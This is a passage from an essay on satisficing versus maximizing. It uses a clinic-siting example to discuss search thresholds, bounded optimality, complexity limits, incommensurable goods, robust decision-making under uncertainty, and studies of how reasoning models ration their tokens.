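| Program | Expected result before computing costs | Cost of computing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 7,000 | 7,833 | 0 | 7,833 |
| Stop at 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Stop at 9,000 | 7,500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Calculate the best threshold, then use it | 8,000 | 300 | 7,700 |

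If the device can run only these programs, the bounded-optimal one stops at 8,000 without deliberating about the threshold. The program that calculates the threshold reaches the same figure but uses up resources equivalent to treating 300 patients. On another machine, or in a district where the quality of sites varied unpredictably, some calculation might be worth the resources it uses.

In Mongin's model, each level leaves out the resources its own calculation uses. Here the designer scores the whole program by what happens when the machine runs it, so the score reflects all the program's thinking, including any about how to think. The machine can follow a fixed threshold without comparing its program with the alternatives. That threshold is justified if the program containing it does at least as well as any other the machine could run.

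The designer still has to find this program, which may be much harder than choosing a site. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines in a broad class of environments where time matters. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which resembles the way computer scientists compare algorithms. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on sufficiently hard problems, it would do as well as the best program if it ran on a machine that was faster by some fixed factor. A designer who aims for this standard can ignore some speed differences that would be very hard to work out exactly.

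When no such proof is available, the designer has to decide how long to look for a better program, and the regress starts again with her. Her search may be easier to justify than the surveyor's, because she can use the result for many decisions. Calculating the best threshold adds about 167 patients per clinic. If doing the calculation means giving up the equivalent of 1,000 patients, it isn't worth doing for one clinic, but the gain exceeds the loss if the agency builds seven under the same conditions. She still has to estimate how many clinics the agency will build and whether conditions will stay the same.

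Bounded optimality therefore justifies a threshold only for a particular machine and environment, and only if the designer has the right scale of value. A program can meet the standard without anyone knowing it. If the designer can't show that her program meets it, she can still defend the program as the best she has found, but the machine might be able to run a better one.

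## How the threshold moves as computing power grows

A faster machine can run programs that a slower one could not, so a threshold that suited the old machine may be too low for the new one. If another step of search takes almost no computing time, an agent that sets its threshold by how much time search takes seems to have no reason to accept anything but the best. Satisficing would then be a temporary measure for agents with slow computers. The stopping formula supports this conclusion for clinic sites, but not for every kind of search.

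### What happens as search gets cheaper

An agent should stop searching once its best option exceeds z, the value at which one more assessment would gain on average exactly what it costs, c. For clinic sites whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 represents 10,000 patients, z is √(2c) below the maximum. If cheaper computing cuts the cost of an assessment from 200 patients to 2, z rises from 2,000 patients below the maximum to 200 below. At 0.02 patients per assessment, it is only 20 below. An agency with twenty sites would then assess all of them about 96% of the time and build on the best, so it would in effect be maximizing.

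Unlike clinic sites, the options in some searches have no maximum value. Suppose the chance that an option is worth more than x is e^(−x), an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The expected gain over an option worth z is then e^(−z), so the threshold is ln(1/c). Kalayci and colleagues use the general form, in which an average of μ gives a threshold of μ ln(μ/c). With an average of 1, dividing the cost c by 100 always adds about 4.6 to the threshold.

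Exceptional options are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose every option is worth at least 1, and the chance that it is worth more than x is 1/x². The expected gain over an option worth z is 1/z, so the threshold is 1/c, and dividing c by 100 multiplies the threshold by 100. The table gives each threshold and, in brackets, the average number of draws needed to reach it.

| Cost of one draw | Uniform (clinic sites) | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
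|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 (5) | 3.9 (50) | 50 (2,500) |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 (50) | 8.5 (5,000) | 5,000 (25 million) |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 (500) | 13.1 (500,000) | 500,000 (250 billion) |

The exponential and heavy-tailed thresholds rise without limit because there is no best option. As long as a draw uses any resources, the agent still stops at the first option that is good enough, no matter how fast its computer is.

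Lowering the cost of each draw doesn't always lower the total cost of a search. As the cost of a draw falls from 0.02 to 0.000002, the average total cost of the clinic search falls from 0.1 to 0.001. In the exponential case it stays at 1, because the agent makes 100 times as many draws when each costs a hundredth as much. In the heavy-tailed case it rises from 50 to 500,000, and is always half the average value of the option the agent ends up with.

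When search takes fewer resources, an agent also has more reason to look before it chooses. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies Weitzman's rule to the choice of which AI model should answer a query. As well as reservation prices, it describes a backup price, which is the fallback value at which an agent would be equally willing to take an option unseen or inspect it first. If the agency has one site left and assessing it means treating 200 fewer patients, the backup price is 2,000 patients. With a fallback worth less than that, the agency should build on the site unseen. With a fallback worth between 2,000 and 8,000, it should assess the site first. If an assessment means treating only 2 fewer patients, that range widens to between 200 and 9,800.

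### What the next hour of computing is worth

Opportunity cost determines c, not the price of hardware. The opportunity cost of an hour of computing is whatever the agent would have achieved with that hour in its best alternative use.

Suppose a small agency has 100 hours of computing a month, a large one has 100,000, and assessing a site takes one hour. The small agency could instead use that hour to schedule ambulances and treat 200 more patients. The large agency has already scheduled its ambulances, but it has so many other good projects waiting that an hour spent on the next one would also treat 200 more patients. Both agencies should therefore stop searching when they find a site for at least 8,000 patients. The large agency can run a thousand times as many searches, but it has no reason to set a higher threshold for each. Its threshold would rise to 9,800 only if it had run out of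 projects that would treat more than 2 patients per hour.

The same is true if computers become faster. If every program runs sixty times faster, an agency can assess a site in a minute instead of an hour, but a minute of computing could now do as much elsewhere as an hour did before. The number of patients who lose out stays the same until the agency starts to run out of worthwhile projects.

Some costs remain even when computing is free. If testing the ground accounts for 50 of the 200 patients that each assessment costs, free computing would raise the threshold to 9,000 and no further. Delay is another such cost. Weitzman counts the loss from going without something while the search continues as part of the cost of search, and his full formula also allows for the time that each draw takes:

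c = β × E[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

Here β is the share of an option's value that remains after the delay of one draw. Suppose computing is free (c = 0), but each draw takes long enough to reduce every option's value by 1% (β = 0.99). The threshold is then about 8,680 patients for clinic sites, 3.4 in the exponential case and 10 in the heavy-tailed case, so even a small loss from delay keeps all three thresholds finite. If a faster computer reduced the loss to 0.01% per draw, the thresholds would rise to about 9,860 patients, 7.2 and 100.

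Weitzman points out that 1 − β can also stand for the chance that investigating an option causes a catastrophic accident that ends the search and eliminates the rewards. A 1% risk of such an accident lowers the threshold by the same amount as a 1% loss from delay, and a faster computer may not reduce the risk.

### Using one answer many times

An agency can reuse a good floor plan, whereas a site can hold only one clinic. Suppose that plans vary in quality as sites do, and that testing each plan means treating 200 fewer patients. An agency building one clinic should stop once it finds a plan that would let the clinic treat at least 8,000 patients. If it is building 100 clinics, any improvement counts 100 times, and each test means only 2 fewer patients per clinic. It should then keep testing until it finds a plan for at least 9,800 patients per clinic, which takes fifty tests on average.

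Using an answer N times divides the computation per use by N. This reduces the shortfall in the uniform case by a factor of √N, adds ln N to the exponential threshold, and multiplies the heavy-tailed threshold by N. An agent that makes the same decision very often can therefore have a very high standard without a faster computer. But the later cases have to be similar enough for the answer to fit, and if the answer is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake N times.

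Developers of language models face the same consideration when they divide computing between training a model and letting it reason about each question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that computing used in training benefits every query, while computing used to answer one query benefits only that query. A developer that expects many queries should therefore put more computing into training, but for a few high-stakes queries it may do better to let the model reason longer.

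Reasoning about a question doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the model can't keep the result for next time. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), models could recover a simple counting operation by reasoning at length, but they needed more reasoning for more letters and had to repeat it on every trial.

### Problems that double with every choice

In many decisions, the options are combinations of smaller choices. If the agency must decide whether to open a clinic at each of twenty sites, it has 2²⁰ possible plans, or just over a million. Each additional site doubles that number. A computer that checks a million plans per second would take about a second for twenty sites, 13 days for forty, and 36,500 years for sixty. A computer a million times faster would take about a second for forty sites and 13 days for sixty. So a million times more computing power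 lets the agency handle only about twenty more sites.

The agency doesn't need to check every plan if it can find a shortcut. But for some problems, no shortcut works in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

One such problem is maximum coverage. Suppose the agency has sixty possible sites, can afford twenty clinics, knows which residents each site would serve, and wants to serve as many different residents as possible. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ plans, and the slower computer would take 133 years to check them. A much simpler "greedy" method first picks the site that serves the most residents, then keeps adding the site that serves the most residents who are still unserved until it has picked twenty. This takes about a thousand checks.

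The greedy method can miss the best plan. Suppose the agency can afford two clinics, and the best two sites would each serve 6,000 residents, with no overlap. A third site would serve 3,100 residents from each of those groups. The greedy method picks the third site first, because it serves 6,200, and can then add only 2,900. The total is 9,100, or 76% of the best plan's 12,000.

The greedy result can't be much worse than this, however. At any stage, the best plan may serve some residents whom the greedy plan doesn't yet. The best plan's k sites together serve all of these residents, so at least one site must serve 1/k of them or more. The greedy method's next choice adds at least as many people, so each step closes at least 1/k of the gap between the two plans. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total. This limit is 25% for two clinics and 35% for ten, and it approaches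 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of clinics grows. The greedy method therefore always serves at least 63% as many residents as the best plan.

Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* showed that this guarantee is essentially the best possible. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage for every map and every number of clinics. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A faster computer can find the best plan for larger towns, but it doesn't change this limit.

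Uncertainty can make a decision hard even when there are only two options. Suppose a clinic on the hill would treat 7,000 patients whatever happens, while one by the river would treat 8,000 if the river doesn't flood and 1,000 if it does. The agency receives a report on flood risk. It knows how engineers produce such reports, but would have to work out how likely this report would be if the river were going to flood and if it weren't. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find the option with the highest expected value in such problems, unless one option is best whatever the truth.

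Settling for nearly the best doesn't help if the guarantee must hold after every possible report. By always building on the hill, the agency can get at least 87.5% of the best expected result without reading the report. Liu's theorem implies that no efficient deterministic method can guarantee more than that unless P = NP, even with only two possible reports. But if the agency needs good results only on average, and the number of possible reports is limited, it can simulate the reporting process many times and very probably come as close to the best as it likes.

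### Whether 63% could be a moral standard

These results may look useful to someone who thinks morality requires only a good enough outcome. Critics usually object that the threshold is arbitrary, but the 63% figure comes from a proof. It may also seem unfair to blame an agency for achieving 63% of the best possible outcome when no efficient method can guarantee more.

But the proof is about the worst possible map, and the agency has a particular one. Suppose the ten clinics it chose greedily would serve 80,000 residents, and adding any unused site would serve at most 500 more. Any ten other sites could then add at most 5,000, so the best plan serves at most 85,000, and the greedy plan reaches at least 94% of that. If the agency's plan reached only 63%, it could use its remaining computing time to try swapping one site for another. The theorem is no reason to stop while the expected gain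 from another swap is worth the computing time.

A comparative moral threshold of 0.63 would also permit the agency to reject a better plan it already knew about. The greedy guarantee can't justify that, because it concerns what a method can find, and the agency has already found something better.

The figure also depends on how the agency describes its aim. With two clinics, the greedy method guarantees 75% of the best possible coverage. If the agency instead wants to serve all 100,000 residents with as few clinics as possible, the method may need about 11.5 times as many clinics as the best plan. Feige proved that no efficient method can guarantee a much better ratio for this problem either, unless algorithms exist that are far faster than computer scientists expect. It would be strange if the agency's obligation to its residents changed so much because it replaced a limit on clinics with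 a target of full coverage.

A guarantee can still be a reason to choose one method over another, especially for an agency that must commit to one before it sees the map. Even then, an agency that maximizes expected value would care how well each method does on the maps it is likely to meet, and a method with no guarantee may do better on those.

### How language models ration their effort

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, have to determine how much computing to use on a problem. Researchers can measure this by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces.

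The models use more tokens on harder problems. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, gave 11 models 40 kinds of question, each in 30 versions that took from one to thirty steps to solve. The rank correlation between steps and tokens, which is 1 if both always rise together, was between 0.875 and 0.995. But when the researchers joined two unrelated maths questions into one, the number of tokens a model used differed from the total for the separate questions by 32% to 53% on average.

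Models may also change their methods as problems grow. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave four models 3,000 puzzles in which two of up to sixteen variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but tended to go through the observations and eliminate pairs that didn't fit when there were more. They switched less often, or not at all, when each observation ruled out fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use computation efficiently even without being rewarded for saving it. But the puzzles varied in size and not in importance, so they don't show whether models reserve effort for the problems where it matters most.

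A harder problem can merit more effort, but not always, since an agent may be unable to solve it anyway. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that one model did best with a budget of 1,000 tokens on the easiest level of a set of maths problems and 7,500 on the hardest. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% as puzzles became much harder, while the models' average use rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Extra effort can also gain very little on problems a model can solve. On the reliability test in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used 252 tokens per question at its lowest setting and 5,162 at its highest, where it scored only 2 percentage points higher, well within the margin of error.

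Some models stop sooner when a problem is probably beyond them. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at maths problems of increasing difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 used 101,700 tokens on the easiest problems and 73,900 on the hardest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 31,300 and 19,900. This would fit the stopping formula if the models could detect that further work was unlikely to succeed, but they may just have run out of approaches to try.

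Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found less sign of such judgement in six open-weight models. On a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, which suggests they tended to give up when they weren't making progress. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare models that solved a puzzle with others that didn't. The contrast was less clear on a test of relational reasoning.

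More reasoning can even make an answer worse. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, collected 7,875 responses from seven models told to reason at various lengths. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points on questions with deep uncertainty, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, but not on comparable questions with definite answers. The effect was weaker in the two most advanced models and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The stopping formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an agent can always keep the best option it has found. A model that keeps reasoning may abandon a good answer, and then the extra reasoning would not be worthwhile even if computing were free.

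Two further experiments tested opportunity cost directly by making models divide a limited number of tokens among several problems. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions. Each exam had a single token budget, and the models could see how many points each question was worth. They mostly worked through the questions in order. With 20 questions, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.48, so later questions tended to receive less. The correlation between effort and points was only 0.11. In the 10-question exams, about a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had also failed with a much larger budget.

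With 5 questions, the models scored an average of 2.6 points higher than when each question had an equal, separate budget. With 20 questions, every model did worse, by an average of 5 points. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but they still didn't favour the valuable questions.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked 20 models, some in two modes, to plan their work before starting. Each model saw up to about 30 problems and had half the tokens it had previously used to attempt them all. It chose which problems to try, in what order, and how many tokens to set aside for each. The plans scored an average of 0.10 on a scale where a random order scores 0 and a plan made with full knowledge of what the model could solve, and how many tokens each problem would take, scores 1. The average fell to −0.60 when the researchers held the models to the number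 of tokens they had set aside for each problem. Giving every selected problem an equal share of the budget recovered 57% of that loss, so the models' own allocations did worse than an equal split.

Another simple rule is to start with the least work that might be enough. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) simulated 121 edits to computer code. Their agent estimated how much of the code it needed to read, made the edit, and read more only if the result failed a check. It completed every task, as did the most reliable alternative, which cost more than six times as much. The simulated agent could always make the edit once it had the right files, so the result concerns wasted effort rather than skill. In a smaller trial with a real model, GPT-4o, reading too much was a milder problem, but the rule still used the fewest resources and the least time.

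## Reasons to settle that more computing does not remove

Even an agent with unlimited free computing may be unable to choose the best option. There might not be one, or the agent's aims might be too vague to determine which option is best. The agent might value things that have no common measure, or it might lack the probabilities it needs for the calculation. Philosophers and planners have used each of these problems to defend settling for something good enough.

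### When every option has a better one

In an example from Tucker, a genie offers someone any level of well-being she names. Well-being has no upper limit, so she could always have named more. The philosopher John Pollock described a similar case in 1983, which Schmidtz retells. An immortal man owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so steadily that he would always do better to wait another day before drinking it.

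A faster computer wouldn't help either of them, because they already know how their options compare. The searches with exponential and heavy-tailed values also had no best option, but each draw used up resources, which gave the agent a reason to stop. The wine's owner has no such reason, because waiting uses up nothing.

Every wish has a better alternative, so under maximizing consequentialism every wish is wrong, and so is making no wish. Even a wish for a million happy years is wrong under the theory, as is a wish for one pleasant afternoon. The philosopher Roy Sorensen accepts a similar conclusion about rationality, holding that any choice is irrational when there is no best option. Tucker reports that many others find it obvious that a person could rationally name some very high level of well-being.

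Bradley's comparative formulas fail here too, because they measure each act against the best alternative, and here there is none. If an act must be at least 90% as good as every alternative, no wish is permissible, because the woman could always have named twice as many units. Allowing a fixed gap of 20 units fails as well, since she could always have named 21 more. An absolute threshold does better, because any wish that reaches it is permissible.

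But the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has pointed out that absolute thresholds can have the same problem. Suppose the wine's quality after d days is 100 − 100/d, so it improves forever but never reaches 100. If the threshold is 120, no day is good enough, and Bradley's absolute formula then requires the owner to choose the best day. There is no best day, so the formula never permits the owner to drink the wine.

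A comparative threshold works in this case if it measures each day against the limit of 100. The wine reaches 90% of that limit on the tenth day, and the owner may drink it then or later. A theory could therefore accept any option that meets either an absolute or a comparative threshold. If values rise without limit, some option will meet the absolute threshold, and if they approach a positive limit, some option will reach 90% of it. But the theory would permit something just as reliably if it used 50% or 99%, or a different absolute figure. The absence of a best option is a reason to have a threshold, but not a reason to choose any particular one.

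Schmidtz thinks a maximizer can explain why the owner should drink the wine at some point. The owner could give himself until the end of the year and pick New Year's Eve. He can't justify choosing that day over the next, but he can justify picking a day, because the only alternative is to wait forever. This doesn't explain why he shouldn't pick tomorrow, which is also better than waiting forever. A maximizer can add that the owner has more reason to pick a later day than an earlier one, but still can't say that any day is late enough.

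She can also point out that real choices rarely have this structure, since a small risk is enough to restore a best option. Suppose the wine's quality is d after d days, but the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day. The expected quality is then d × 0.99^d, which is highest after 99 or 100 days.

The genie's offer also doesn't support Slote's view that people may settle for enough when they could easily have more. As Tucker argues, someone who wants as much well-being as possible still has to name a figure. She settles because nobody could fully achieve her aim, not because she wants only a certain amount. If the gods had set no limit on the warrior's wish, he couldn't fairly be blamed for not making the best one. But that wouldn't explain why he may stop at making his family comfortable when he could have asked for ten times as much.

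### Aims with no exact finishing line

Tenenbaum, who poses a dilemma for other defences of satisficing, bases his own defence on long-term projects. In his example, a woman wants to run a marathon, but she also loves singing and can't sing while she trains. Her aim is vague in several ways, with no exact date by which she must run the race and no exact number of minutes of training she must do. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than go for a run, and one second makes no significant difference to her chances of being ready.

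At each moment, it therefore seems rational for her to keep singing. But if she always does, she will never train, and she will end up with a result she considered unacceptable all along. There may be no precise moment at which she left it too late, or none she could have recognized.

Tenenbaum concludes that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. In his view, a person who has made running a project but also wants to sing may, at each moment, either do what she most prefers or go running for the sake of the project. Over the whole period, she must run often enough, but she must not always run, because then she would never sing.

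Since she can't pursue both aims without limit, she has to revise them. Tenenbaum suggests that she aim for "enough singing given that I am also training for a marathon", and for enough training given that she is also a singer. She can't aim for the most singing compatible with the race. One more millisecond of singing would never make the difference to her training, or she could never know that it would, so if she tried to reach the maximum she would keep singing until it was too late. She can succeed only by doing enough of both. The argument doesn't depend on how quickly she can think, and Tenenbaum holds that it applies even to a perfectly rational agent in "a frictionless world".

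A maximizer can reply that tiny effects add up. Suppose the woman has 400 free hours before the race to split between singing and training. An hour of singing is worth 1 unit to her and finishing the marathon is worth 900. She doesn't know how much training she needs, but after t hours her chance of finishing is t/(t + 100). She should train for 200 hours, which gives her a two-thirds chance of finishing and an expected total of 200 + 600 = 800 units. Training for 100 hours would give her 750, and 300 hours would give her 775. The calculation includes the very slight drop in her chance of finishing from each extra second of singing.

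Tenenbaum would question the figure of 900. He considers the philosopher Frank Ramsey's procedure for working out someone's preferences, in which a theorist asks about a long series of hypothetical trade-offs. The woman could answer the questions, but Tenenbaum sees no guarantee that her answers would reflect anything significant, such as a stable tendency to behave in certain ways. She may care more about the marathon than about singing without having an exact rate at which she would trade one for the other. In his view, instrumental rationality, which concerns taking the means to one's ends, requires her to make her aims compatible but doesn't tell her how.

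So his argument depends on whether a rational person must have such a rate. If she must, a maximum exists and a good enough calculation could find it. Otherwise, her aims don't determine a maximum, so more computing can't find one.

The argument is less useful to a satisficing consequentialist, whose theory normally comes with its own ranking of outcomes. An agency that cares only about the number of patients it treats doesn't have to reconcile that aim with another. Tenenbaum says he isn't concerned with satisficing as a moral theory.

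Tenenbaum does explain where a threshold could come from. The woman's projects roughly determine what counts as an acceptable marathon and an acceptable amount of singing, but the threshold also depends on how she chose to reconcile them. One person might be content with a song a week and another might want two hours a day, and both could be rational. He also thinks that no precise figure could replace "often enough".

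His account does not give her general permission to turn down improvements that have no drawbacks. He notes that someone with a project usually prefers a better version of it. A person building a house will choose bricks over papier mâché, other things being equal. If a new coach could make the woman faster with the same hours of training and no other drawback, the vagueness of her aims would not give her a reason to refuse.

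### Options that nothing beats

Some philosophers think that certain goods have no common measure, however clear people are about what they want. Tenenbaum cites Michael Byron's *Simon's Revenge* (2005) as an example of the view that satisficing may suit such goods better than maximizing. Artinger and colleagues note that Simon's separate aspiration levels allow for such goods.

Suppose the agency wants to train nurses as well as treat patients, and there is no fact about how many treated patients a trained nurse is worth. The agency has fully assessed three sites.

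| Site | Patients treated | Nurses trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 9,000 | 40 |
| Station | 7,500 | 70 |
| Market | 8,500 | 35 |

The hill site is better than the market site on both counts, but neither the hill nor the station is better than the other. No site is best in the sense of being at least as good as every alternative. But no alternative is better than the hill or the station, so the agency can reasonably choose either.

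If the agency's aspirations are 7,000 patients and 30 nurses, all three sites are good enough. A surveyor following Simon's procedure might accept the market site because she found it first. Once the agency knows about all three, though, the lack of a common measure gives it no reason to choose the market site over the hill site, because the two are easy to compare and the market site is worse.

Schmidtz similarly argues that someone torn between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him may find that neither choice is best. He may simply have to pick one, but he can still reject any option that serves neither his cause nor his family. Schmidtz thinks appealing to happiness won't settle the matter, because different sources of happiness can't replace one another. A good marriage, for example, doesn't make up for a ruined career. Schmidtz accepts the risk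 of such conflicts because it comes with having ideals and loved ones that people value for their own sake.

A maximizing consequentialist can permit either the hill or the station without a threshold, because neither site has an alternative that is better overall. The genie's offer is different because every wish has a better alternative. Tenenbaum also regards gaps in a person's preferences as compatible with maximizing, and *We Are Optimizers* answers arguments from incommensurability by including instrumental satisficing in its account of optimizing.

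Choosing among incomparable options can still lead to a bad result if the agency considers them one pair at a time. Suppose it provisionally chooses the hill, then switches to the station, which is no worse overall, and later to the market, which is no worse than the station because it would treat 1,000 more patients. Each switch looks permissible, but the market is worse than the hill. The agency can prevent this without a threshold by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down and could still choose.

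A threshold would make a difference if the agency found a fourth site that would treat 9,500 patients and train no nurses. No other site would beat it, because it would treat the most patients, but it would fall short of the aspiration of 30 nurses. The agency might have a good reason for that figure, such as needing 30 new nurses to keep the clinic open. But that reason would have nothing to do with the difficulty of comparing nurses with patients.

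### When nobody knows the probabilities

The agency's original choice between the river and the hill relied on a known 10% chance of flooding. Artinger and colleagues call this a decision under risk, because the agency knows everything that could happen and how likely it is. Under ambiguity, it would know what could happen but not the probabilities. Under uncertainty, as they use the word, it couldn't list everything that could happen. Savage thought expected utility theory was unsuitable for such cases, and gave the example of planning a picnic, where something may happen that nobody could have foreseen.

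Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing is usually inferior to optimizing under risk, but can outperform complex methods when a problem is uncertain or intractable. They treat intractable problems, such as chess, separately from uncertain ones. More computing helps with intractable problems, but it won't let an agency work out how often a river will flood if the evidence is missing.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, consider a student choosing among six colleges. The usual advice is to list what matters to her, give each item a weight, score every college and choose the one with the highest total. But her scores are guesses, her priorities may change, and she can't predict whether she will like her roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. Schwartz and colleagues instead recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what would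 be good enough and then choosing the college that would provide it under the widest range of possible futures. They base this advice on how little people can know about the future rather than on their limited ability to process information.

Suppose the agency again has to choose between the river clinic, which would treat 8,000 patients unless a flood destroyed it, and the hill clinic, which would certainly treat 7,000. The 10% risk of flooding is now a best guess based on very little evidence. An agency that maximizes expected value using that guess would still choose the river clinic. A robust satisficer with a threshold of 6,000 would choose the hill clinic, which meets the threshold whatever the risk of flooding. The river clinic's expected value meets it only if the risk is 25% or less.

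If the threshold is 7,100, however, the hill clinic never meets it, while the river clinic meets it at any risk up to 11.25%, so the robust satisficer builds by the river. The choice depends on the threshold, which the method doesn't supply. The method also still involves maximizing. Schwartz and colleagues say that the student maximizes her confidence that the outcome will be good enough.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy, focusing on Robust Decision Making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. Analysts use computers to simulate many possible futures and see where each policy succeeds or fails. In a 2000 study, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions representing the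 range of plausible futures. The combination could do better than a tax alone under some conditions, such as when people could learn about new technologies by adopting them. More computing lets analysts test more futures, but that doesn't show how likely each one is.

Some advocates also want a policy to do reasonably well on different measures of value, which would help if the objective itself were mistaken.

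The philosopher John Broome thinks policymakers should make the best estimates they can and maximize expected value, even when their evidence about climate change doesn't settle the probabilities. The usual objection is that a policy chosen this way may do very badly on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. If the risk of flooding were 40%, for example, the river clinic's expected value would be only 4,800.

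A maximizer can reply that the agency should have allowed for this in its estimate. If it thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely to be the true risk, its overall estimate should be 25%. The river clinic's expected value is then 6,000, and the agency should build on the hill, with no need for robust satisficing. But an agency with too little evidence to estimate the flood risk may also have too little to judge how likely each estimate is to be right.

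### Whether robustness brings the probabilities back

Robust satisficing needs a way to tell whether one range of assumptions is wider than another. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this may amount to assigning probabilities after all. Choosing the option that is acceptable in the most futures gives the same result as maximizing expected value when every future is treated as equally likely and each outcome counts as 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

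The result can also depend on how analysts describe the futures. Suppose a clinic by the river would fail only in a flood, and one by the station would fail only if the railway closed. If the analysts list a flood, a closure and an uneventful future, each clinic succeeds in two futures out of three. If they divide the flood into a spring flood and an autumn flood, the river clinic succeeds in two out of four and the station clinic in three out of four. The station clinic now looks more robust, though the analysts have learned nothing about either clinic.

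Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer for planners who compare sets of probabilities instead of possible futures. On some accounts, the rational response to imprecise evidence is an equally imprecise opinion, which philosophers represent as a set of probabilities. No member of the set is the correct one, so a planner who measures how much of the set favours an option is not estimating the chance that a particular member is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. The answer also doesn't work for planners who count possible futures, since exactly one of those futures will come about.

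Even if robustness matters, planners might not need a threshold. They could choose the option that is best on the widest range of probabilities, a rule that the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this rule and robust satisficing to voting methods in which each set of probabilities casts votes. Under Starr's rule, a set's only vote goes to the option that is best on that set, whereas under robust satisficing a vote goes to every option that is acceptable on it.

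When people can vote only for their favourite, similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. If planners then divide the combination into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, each might receive 30%, and the tax alone would win. If voters could approve several options, supporters of the combination would probably approve both versions, so dividing it would be much less likely to change the winner.

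This is a reason to use a threshold, and specifically an absolute one. Planners often define an acceptable policy as one that comes close to the best available in each future. Adding a new policy can then raise the standard and make an old policy unacceptable, so the winner may again depend on which alternatives the planners list. A fixed standard avoids this problem. But Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting methods might do even better without any threshold, and they consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

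It is also unclear what kind of rule robust satisficing is meant to be. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* considers whether to treat methods like this as new criteria of rightness. A maximizer could accept it as a decision procedure if it tended to produce good results. But nobody has yet seen the long-term results of policies chosen this way, so Mogensen and Thorstad think its appeal must rest mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice rational.

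Robust satisficing, as a criterion, need not permit the gratuitous losses that Slote's view permits. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that it could be a necessary but not sufficient condition of a rational choice. If one hill site would certainly treat 7,000 patients and a second would certainly treat 7,500, both would meet a threshold of 6,000 on every assumption about flooding. The agency could still rule out the first site because the second is better whatever happens.

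They think the case for an absolute threshold is especially strong when the danger is a global catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if by then nobody could have prevented it. Here the threshold is based on what is at stake rather than on the available options. But it doesn't help planners choose between policies that avoid catastrophe equally well, and it gives the agency no reason to set its standard at 6,000 patients instead of 7,100.

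## Good-enough standards in agents with expected-value objectives

The designer of an automated agent has to decide whether a good-enough threshold applies to an option's expected value or to the result the agent actually gets. The two can lead to very different choices. Suppose the health agency has a computer program that chooses one of three outreach schemes, and only the number of patients treated matters.

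| Scheme | Patients treated | Expected value | Chance of treating at least 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 for certain | 60 | 100% |
| B | 200 or 0, equally likely | 100 | 50% |
| C | 70 (90% chance) or 0 (10% chance) | 63 | 90% |

The designer could give the program any of these rules:

| Rule | Schemes it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | B |
| Require an expected value of at least 60 | A, B and C |
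| Maximize the chance of treating at least 60 | A |
| Maximize expected value, given at least a 90% chance of treating 60 | C |

Requiring an expected value of 60 excludes nothing here. It would even permit a scheme whose only benefit is a one-in-a-million chance of treating 60 million patients. The requirement also leaves the program's behaviour partly undefined, because it doesn't determine which of the passing schemes the program chooses. The program might take the first it finds, the cheapest, or one at random, and its safety depends on which rule it uses.

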